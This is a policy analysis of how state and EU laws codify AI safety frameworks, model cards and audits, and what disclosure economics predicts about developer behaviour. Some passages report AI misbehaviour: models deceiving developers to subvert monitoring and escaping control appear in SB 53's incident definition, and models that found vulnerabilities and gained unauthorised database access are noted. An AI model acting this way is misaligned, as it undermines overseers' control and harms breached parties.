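# Do AI Safety Frameworks and Model Cards Change Developer Behaviour Once the Law Requires Them?

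## What companies did voluntarily and what the laws now require

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, publish two kinds of document about the dangers of their models. A safety framework sets out how a company tests its strongest models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. A model card, which some companies call a system card, accompanies a particular model and reports its uses, limits and test results. Some companies also pay for an independent audit, in which an outside party examines whether safety or security measures exist and work as stated. Companies began all three practices voluntarily, but since 2025 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have codified parts of them as legal duties.

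Requiring safety frameworks and model cards by law may not change developers' behaviour much, because the companies with the most to report were often reporting already. The effect may also differ between early adopters, which had these documents before any law required them, and late adopters, which had nothing or only a token version when the laws passed.

### The voluntary practices

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and most later safety frameworks resemble it in outline. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and set security measures and release limits for each level. It required Anthropic to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle.

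Model cards are older than safety frameworks. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019 as short, standard summaries of how a model performs and for whom. The system card that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 was much longer and focused on the model's dangers. In it, OpenAI reported that an outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had tested early versions of the model and found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources unaided.

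Audits are the least developed of the three. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an accredited certification firm had found that it conformed to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. This was an audit in the ordinary sense, since an outsider checked the company's processes against a written standard, but it is little evidence of whether any particular safeguard would withstand a determined attacker.

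Governments first tried to spread the frameworks by agreement. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Twelve companies published frameworks under the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some signatories missed the deadline without consequence, because the commitments carried no penalty and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

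### California's SB 53, duty by duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the Act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a research archive of AI laws, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, both reproduce the Act's text.

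A developer's duties depend on the computing power it uses for training and on its revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

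The act also has a narrow subject, "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Much of a typical model card covers topics outside this definition, such as bias, privacy and factual errors.

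A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish what the act calls a "frontier AI framework". The company can use the safety framework it already had, or write a separate compliance framework for the purpose. Either way it must describe how it approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
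- applying mitigations in light of the test results
- reviewing tests and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs fresh disclosures
- securing the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model)
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
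- governing itself so that all of this actually happens
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

These duties require developers to describe what they do. The legislature set no threshold, prescribed no test and named no mitigation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, makes the same point. It says developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but not to any particular standard. On that reading, a thin framework could well be lawful. The law also doesn't require a company to hold back a model whose risks exceed the threshold, as companies promised in Seoul, unless the company puts such a promise in its own framework.

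A large developer that departs from its own framework now breaks state law, so any promise it puts there is binding. This duty to comply is the largest change from the voluntary regime. But the developer can also rewrite the framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and after a "material modification" it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not define "material", no official has to approve the change, and the new version may be weaker than the old one.

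The legal counterpart of the model card is the transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, a website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. A company can comply by putting this information in an ordinary model card, so the duty may require little new writing from early adopters whose cards are already detailed.

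Transparency reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. For models in internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement in response to the bill's opponents.

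All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. An incident can qualify without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin in 2027.

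The act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are carrying out their framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

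The act's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A draft of the act also protected contractors, but the final version does not.

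The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier draft had set it at $10 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must publish and report but face no civil penalty under that part of the act.

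SB 53 as enacted does not require an annual audit, though some summaries list one among its duties. The error comes from amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July 2025. They would have required third parties to audit developers every year for compliance with the developers' own protocols, starting in 2030 so that an AI auditing industry had time to grow. Legislators dropped this requirement before the final votes. The law still requires developers to describe any use of third parties, which a company can do without hiring an auditor.

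### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, then rewrote it to follow California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in March 2026. It has the same thresholds and ten topics as California's law, and nearly the same transparency report. The rewrite cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

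Most of the remaining differences make New York's version stricter. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. An office inside the Department of Financial Services will administer the act at the developers' expense and can write rules, including ones that add reporting requirements. SB 53 created no regulator of this kind. However, the New York act has no whistleblower section and no audit duty.

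Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the ceremony, although the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added mandatory independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to examine whether it has complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, and to publish a redacted copy of the report. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The sections on transparency reports and incidents carry no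 later date, so on a plain reading they start in 2027.

The European rules are structured differently. The AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models directly and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission received in July 2025, or by other means. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that decline must still comply with the act. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways.

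Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories write a framework and, for each model, a report, much as in California, but they send the full documents to the Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher who counts public documents could therefore miss much of what developers write under the European rules.

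The Commission's timetable, reproduced in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), applied the duties from 2 August 2025 and made them enforceable from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. Enforcement against model providers began in August 2026 as planned, although European legislators postponed the act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, which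 is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

| | Voluntary form | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Company policy, from 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish and comply with; ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics as California | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
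| **Model card** | At the company's discretion | Transparency report by release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Model report to the AI Office |
| **Independent audit** | A few companies, on their own terms | None | None | Every year, by a third party | No annual compliance audit; outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
| **Start date** | – | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026, older models 2 August 2027 |
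| **Who checks** | Nobody with legal powers | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Auditor; state emergency agency; Attorney General | AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

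As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. The duties under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* start on 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's official page of the state's code (2026).

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The fullest defence of making companies follow rules they write themselves is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma because AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong practices, yet waiting for proof leaves society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and requires them to disclose it, while public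 bodies gain the means to check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, a more demanding bill, in 2024. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) makes a similar case, arguing that prescriptive rules cannot keep pace with the technology.

SB 53 plainly includes the trust half of this approach, but much less of the verification half. It gives no agency the power to inspect a model or demand a company's test records. The state relies on confidential summaries and incident reports from the companies, information from whistleblowers, and comparisons of published promises with visible conduct. Ziosi and colleagues themselves call the law a first step and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation. Since working on the report, one member of the writing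 group has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. None of this refutes the argument, but the people making it have a stake in the design, and the report was published only ten months after the law took effect.

### Four outcomes, and the problem of showing cause

A law like SB 53 could change four different things, and arguments about whether it "works" often slide from one to another:

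- Publication: whether the documents exist and the public can read them.
- Content: what companies promise and disclose in them.
- Adherence: whether a company does what it promised in its own framework.
- Harm: whether serious incidents become rarer or less severe.

A developer can improve on publication, content or adherence without improving on the other two. A late adopter might publish its first framework the week a law takes effect but fill it with generalities, which would be progress on publication but hardly any on content. An early adopter might delete a promise it was likely to break, which would make its adherence look better by making its content worse.

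The more important outcomes are also harder to observe. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its documents, but finding changes in their content requires a careful comparison of successive versions. Outsiders mostly can't see whether the company follows them, and learn of it through audits, leaks, lawsuits or the company's own admissions. The harms that SB 53 addresses involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A few years without such an event would not show whether the law was preventing catastrophes or having no effect.

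Even if a researcher finds a change, such as fuller accounts of outside testing in the model cards of 2026, it will be difficult to attribute it to the law. Only twelve companies published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, so a change of leadership or strategy at one of them can move the average. There is also no good comparison group. New York's act will apply to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the American AI market at roughly 40%, as Dougherty reported. A large American developer not covered by any of these laws would be hard to find. The $500 million revenue threshold separates companies with heavier and lighter duties, but few firms below it can afford a 10^26-operation training run.

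The laws also overlap. European duties began in August 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 the next month, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act that December. A framework revised in the winter of 2025 could be a response to any of them, and most of the companies would have needed a single text to satisfy several. Companies could also have acted before the deadlines. They had known since SB 1047 in 2024 that California might legislate, and they were consulted during the months of drafting the European Code. If they did act early, comparing documents from just before and just after 1 January 2026 will understate the laws' effect. Counting every earlier improvement as anticipation of the laws would overstate it, since the Seoul commitments and ordinary competition also encouraged those improvements.

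Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Any developer would probably have written more about cybersecurity after that, even without the law.

Legislators took the framework and the model card from the companies, as their own findings acknowledge, so a close match between a company's document and a statute may mean only that the statute copied the company's practice. Stronger evidence would be a company doing something it had resisted or ignored until the law required it, especially if the timing fits one law and not the others. The audit duty in Illinois may eventually offer such a test, because no other state has one.

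In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that it was too early to tell what the new legal requirements would achieve. SB 53 had then been in force for about a month, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. There are now eleven months of Californian practice and four months of European enforcement to examine. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away.

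## What theory predicts when a voluntary practice becomes compulsory

Eleven months of practice is a short record, so it helps to work out beforehand which changes would be surprising. Economists have asked since about 1980 why sellers disclose the quality of their products when no law requires it. Their best-known answer implies that a disclosure law changes the behaviour of only the worst firms. But that answer rests on strong assumptions and concerns facts about a product, whereas a safety framework consists largely of promises.

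### Why good firms disclose without a law

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may report or conceal each of them, but cannot lie. The buyer knows that the salesman would mention anything favourable, and so treats silence with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad. The salesman therefore does best by revealing everything. The economist Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a little earlier.

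Economists call the result "unravelling" because, in a market with many sellers, the sellers disclose one after another, starting with the best. The best seller discloses to stand out. This lowers the average quality of those still silent, so the second-best seller now gains by disclosing too. The process continues until only the worst seller is left, with nothing to gain by disclosing.

The process stops early if disclosure costs something. Suppose five AI developers have safety qualities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A developer gains one unit for each point of quality that observers credit it with, and disclosure costs 15 units. Observers assume that each silent developer has the average quality of all the silent ones.

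- If all five are silent, each gets 50. The developers at 100 and 75 would get 85 and 60 by disclosing, after the cost, so they disclose.
- The three still silent now average 25. The developer at 50 would get 35 by disclosing, so it discloses as well.
- The last two average 12.5. The developer at 25 would get only 10 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and so does the developer at 0.

A law that makes all five disclose changes what two of them do. The developer at 25 drops from 12.5 to 10, the developer at 0 drops from 12.5 to −15, and the top three are unaffected. Together, the five are worse off by 30, the cost of the two extra disclosures. More generally, Dranove and Jin (2010) report in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this literature, that compulsory disclosure is wasteful if cost is the only reason for silence. A defence of the mandate therefore has to rely on benefits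 the example leaves out. The bottom two might improve once everyone can see their scores, or the public might need to know the scores even if the developers' customers do not care.

Applied to SB 53, the argument predicts that late adopters will start publishing and early adopters will carry on much as before.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling, including that quality has a single dimension, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Most of these assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. The most damaging problem is that developers can make false or incomplete disclosures that buyers cannot check. Milgrom's model excludes this problem because the salesman cannot lie and the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

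Outsiders have no such check on an AI developer. A company can write that it tested a model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, and almost nobody outside the company has the test records. If any of the five developers can claim a score of 100 and nobody can disprove it, the claims carry no information, so observers credit everyone with 50 and the best developer gains nothing by making a claim. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem with descriptions of training data, which are hard to check by querying the finished model. *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?* (Cooper, 2023) finds it with privacy policies. Customers sometimes learn that a company broke its privacy promises, but the absence of reported violations does not show that the company kept them.

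Cooper's remedy is a penalty for deception large enough to turn "cheap talk" into credible commitments. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so in principle it could make early adopters' existing claims easier to believe, a benefit the five-developer example leaves out. This effect would be weak at best because the maximum penalty is $1 million.

Customers may also be inattentive. Suppose they infer nothing from silence and credit every silent developer with the industry average of 50. The developer at 50 then stays silent and saves its 15, only the top two disclose voluntarily, and a mandate changes the behaviour of three developers instead of two. Inattention therefore increases the number of developers a mandate affects, but fewer people will use the information it reveals. Customers have little reason to consider catastrophic risk in particular. A firm buying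 a coding assistant wants to know whether the code works, but if a stranger used the same model to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people.

In a variant of Milgrom's analysis, even an attentive buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. SB 53 leaves room for similar selection because it requires summaries of large developers' risk assessments and largely lets the developers choose what to include.

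### How strong a promise a firm will make

Unravelling explains little about commitments, such as the framework promises that SB 53 makes binding. A second invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, shows what might happen when such promises become binding.

Suppose a developer can promise to hold back any model that passes a certain danger threshold until it has adequate safeguards. This strong promise gains the developer 20 through the trust of customers, staff and officials. There is a 30% chance that one of its models will pass the threshold. The developer must then either keep the promise and lose 200 from delay and missed business, or break it and lose 30 in reputation. A vague promise brings no gain or loss.

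On average, making the strong promise and keeping it is worth 20 − 0.3 × 200 = −40, while making it and breaking it is worth 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 11. Without a law, the developer therefore makes the strong promise and breaks it if the occasion arises. This assumes that observers cannot tell in advance which developers mean what they write. A law adds a fine to the 30 that the developer loses by breaking the promise. The expected fine in the table is the fine multiplied by the chance that a developer in breach has to pay it.

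| Legal rule | Vague promise | Strong promise, kept | Strong promise, broken | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0 | −40 | 11 | Promises, then breaks |
| Expected fine of 1 | 0 | −40 | 10.7 | Promises, then breaks |
| Expected fine of 100 | 0 | −40 | −19 | Makes only the vague promise |
| Legal minimum on content, expected fine of 1 | Unlawful | −40 | 10.7 | Promises, then breaks |
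| Legal minimum on content, expected fine of 100 | Unlawful | −40 | −19 | Promises, then breaks |
| Legal minimum on content, expected fine of 200 | Unlawful | −40 | −49 | Promises and keeps |

In this model, an expected fine of $1 million does not change the developer's behaviour. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, so the expected fine cannot exceed that even if California catches every breach. Once the expected fine passes about $37 million, the developer responds by promising less. As long as a vague promise is lawful and costs nothing, no fine of any size leads the developer to make a strong promise and keep it.

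If the law sets minimum content for a safety framework, the developer can no longer make a vague promise. Once a model crosses the threshold, keeping the promise costs the developer $200 million, while breaking it costs $30 million plus any fine. The expected fine therefore has to exceed $170 million to make keeping the promise the less expensive choice. The European maximum, $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, would be enough if the company put its chance of paying the full amount above about 57%.

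SB 53 contains no such minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by an advocacy group, points out that a company could lawfully write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. New York's RAISE Act had a minimum before it was rewritten. It required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

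The table also leaves out that a developer can escape a strong promise without breaking it by rewriting its framework, as SB 53 allows. If withdrawing a promise does no more damage to the developer's reputation than breaking one, then promising now and withdrawing later is worth at least 11, however large the fine is. A heavy fine would then lead developers to revise their frameworks before breaking a promise, without changing their conduct.

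The developer can also decide that its model has not reached the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has written that the policy's original form created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him and adds that he does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

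It is uncertain how much reputation a developer would lose. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of firms that build products on another company's model, assumes that those firms bear the reputational losses from safety accidents. It assumes that the model's developer bears none directly, because the developer does not fully control how others deploy the model. If broken promises work in a similar way, 30 is too high a figure for the developer's reputational loss.

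On the other hand, breaking the law may cost much more than the fine. American privacy law is an earlier case of binding firms to promises they wrote themselves, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced companies' own privacy policies since the late 1990s (Solove and Hartzog, *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, 2014). According to Cooper, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop when it brings a privacy case through its own administrative process. Yet these orders typically last twenty years and can force costly changes to a business. MLex's *FTC privacy enforcement focuses on deception, not unfairness* argues that the agency's focus on deception gives companies an incentive to write vaguer policies. In the example, the developer would switch to the vague promise if lawyers' fees, investor lawsuits and headlines about lawbreaking added about 37 to the cost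 of a breach, so even a law with a trivial fine could weaken promises.

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) reaches a similar result from a formal model of environmental disclosure. In the model, activists may audit a company and punish it for publishing good news while hiding bad news. More pressure from activists reduces this practice, but it also leads some companies to disclose less. Companies expected to perform poorly disclose more, while those expected to perform well may stop altogether. Lyon and Maxwell contrast BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change and was denounced at the 2002 Earth Summit, with Exxon, which was openly sceptical about climate change and attracted less attention from activists. The parallel with safety frameworks is loose because the model covers selective disclosure of facts, not promises, but it suggests that enforcement could push early and late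 adopters in opposite directions.

### Rules that bind competitors too

Much of the 200 in the example is business that goes to rivals while the developer waits. Suppose that business is worth 150. If a law made every rival stop at the same threshold, keeping the promise would cost the developer only 50. The promise would then be worth making (20 − 0.3 × 50 = 5), and an expected fine of just over 20 would be enough to make the developer keep it. A shared rule can therefore work with a modest penalty, whereas a rule on one company would need a very large one.

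Companies make this argument themselves. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 because it would formalise what leading developers already did, and because without it those developers might put growth before safety. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, later told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

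However, SB 53 puts developers on equal terms in only part of the competition. Every large developer must pay to write and publish a framework, so a careful company no longer bears that cost alone. But each company chooses its own thresholds and what to do when they are reached, so one that promises to stop will still stop alone, with the 150 at stake as before.

A leading company might also want regulation because it raises rivals' costs. In the five-developer example, the top three already pay 15 each to disclose. A mandate would cost them nothing extra but would cost each of the two rivals that don't disclose 15, so the top three could favour it even if it did nothing for safety. Economists have long suspected the same of licensing and minimum quality standards, which Dranove and Jin describe as possible ways to control entry, assure quality or both. When OpenAI published a proposal for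 federal rules in 2026, most commentators asked why the company had written it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The details of SB 53 count against this explanation. As Lawfare points out, the heaviest duties fall on the most powerful companies. Smaller developers don't have to write a framework, and a competitor above the revenue threshold can write one at trivial cost. The explanation is more plausible for compulsory audits, which have a substantial fixed cost. It would also be more plausible if incumbents lobbied to lower the threshold than if they asked for minimum standards that bound themselves.

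### Displaced effort and premature standards

A mandate can also reduce what companies do voluntarily. Dranove and Jin describe two ways this may happen. First, a company that has to publish whatever it finds may investigate less. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. Second, if the law covers only one dimension of quality, a company may invest in that dimension and cut back on the others.

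Because California's SB 53 prescribes no particular test, a developer that expects an alarming result could choose an easier test. The act leaves out bias, privacy and factual errors, so model card sections on those topics could get less attention if the same staff now write the disclosures it requires. Disclosure can also create evidence for other lawsuits. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally ignore a duty to describe its training data if the penalty for silence is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that an honest description would create.

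A legal requirement also removes a signal, because publishing a framework at all set a company apart while frameworks were voluntary. Once every large developer must have one, observers learn nothing from its existence, and a careful company has to find another way to stand out. It might put its more ambitious commitments in a document the law does not cover, as Anthropic did by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from a compliance framework written for SB 53. This preserves the voluntary commitments, but the state cannot enforce them.

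Lawmakers may also fix a practice in law too early, before anyone knows whether it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation raise this objection to copying SB 53 at federal level. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can correct its definitions, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members agree that it needs changing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is more favourable, arguing that rules on disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experiment in a way that technical requirements and approvals before release would not. SB 53 is less rigid than a law that named particular tests, but it does fix the basic form, a framework with thresholds plus a report for each release. Companies had been using that form for barely two years when Newsom signed the bill.

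### Who should write the rules

The promise example supports a legal minimum on content only if legislators know which promise to require. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts this in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay. Ball expects that officials writing safety standards for frontier developers would probably make safety and security worse. Ball also argues that advanced AI will itself change which safeguards are possible and desirable, so even a good standard could soon be out of date. Ball wants "technologists rather than technocrats" to take the lead, and considers SB 53's lack of prescribed content at least partly a strength.

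This makes verification more important, as Ball acknowledges. If the state lets companies decide what their frameworks say, someone has to check that they follow them, and SB 53 creates no mechanism for that. Ball proposes private verifiers under federal oversight, perhaps with insurers requiring companies to use them, but warns that the industry could capture the verifiers, their fees could keep out new companies, or their checks could become a formality. Ball has an interest in the proposal, as an adviser to an organisation that promotes AI verification and the holder of a small equity stake in an AI insurance start-up.

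Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group that tracks whether companies follow their safety policies, replies that checking is of little use if the promises are hollow. An auditor who examined a thin compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it. Gallagher thinks companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones.

Ball and Gallagher disagree less than this suggests. Both take financial reporting as their model, in which a private nonprofit body writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees it and outside firms audit the accounts. Neither wants legislators to write technical standards. They differ on what to do until a similar body exists for AI. Ball would accept company-written rules and add verification, while Gallagher thinks the companies have already shown that they will weaken such rules. In the promise example, verification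 without minimum content makes a breach more expensive and so encourages vaguer promises. But in the same example, a badly chosen minimum could cost a developer 200 without improving safety.

### Predictions

If these arguments are roughly right, the evidence from companies' documents and conduct should show the following.

- Late adopters publish frameworks and model cards around the time the duties start, while early adopters publish about as much as before. Many new disclosures by early adopters at the same dates would count against the unravelling account.
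- Cheap promises, such as to run tests or appoint a responsible officer, survive codification. Promises to pause development or hold back a model become vaguer, disappear or move to documents that the law does not cover. If costly promises survive unchanged, the likeliest reason is that companies do not fear the penalties.
- Revisions cluster shortly before a duty takes effect or shortly before a new model would trigger a commitment. Revisions that follow competitors' releases instead would point to commercial pressure more than to the law.
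- Alleged breaches mostly concern commitments that would have delayed a release. Companies comply more fully with vague commitments, so a rising rate of adherence may reflect weaker promises.
- Effort shifts towards the topics in the statutes, and model cards become thinner on bias, privacy and other subjects outside them.
- The same company responds more to the European rules than to California's, because the fines are hundreds of times larger and a regulator can demand its records.
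- Independent audits of compliance remain rare among late adopters until Illinois requires them in 2028.

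## How safety frameworks were rewritten as the laws arrived

Safety frameworks are public, so anyone can compare versions to see which promises companies dropped, kept or added. The leading companies weakened their pause commitments, as economic theory predicts for promises that are expensive to keep. But some of this weakening happened before California passed its law, and competition explains it at least as well as legal risk does.

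### What the frameworks promised at the outset

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve company frameworks published under the Seoul commitments. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). Two researchers split the initial scoring, two others checked the scores for consistency, and the group published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

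Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. But a framework that combined the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more by copying one another.

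It is less clear that one company could carry out all those promises. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Some of the lowest scores were on matters that determine whether a framework can be enforced. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check, and most frameworks left decisions about pausing to management's discretion. A company that decides for itself what risk is "acceptable" can hardly break a promise to keep risk acceptable. So when SB 53 required large developers to follow their own frameworks, the typical framework gave California little to enforce.

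Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their commitments. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Its commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency also became "we may notify".

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the number from its framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, changing "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" to acceleration "from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". For the first time, it allowed itself to justify a release by citing how little risk a model added compared with competitors' models.

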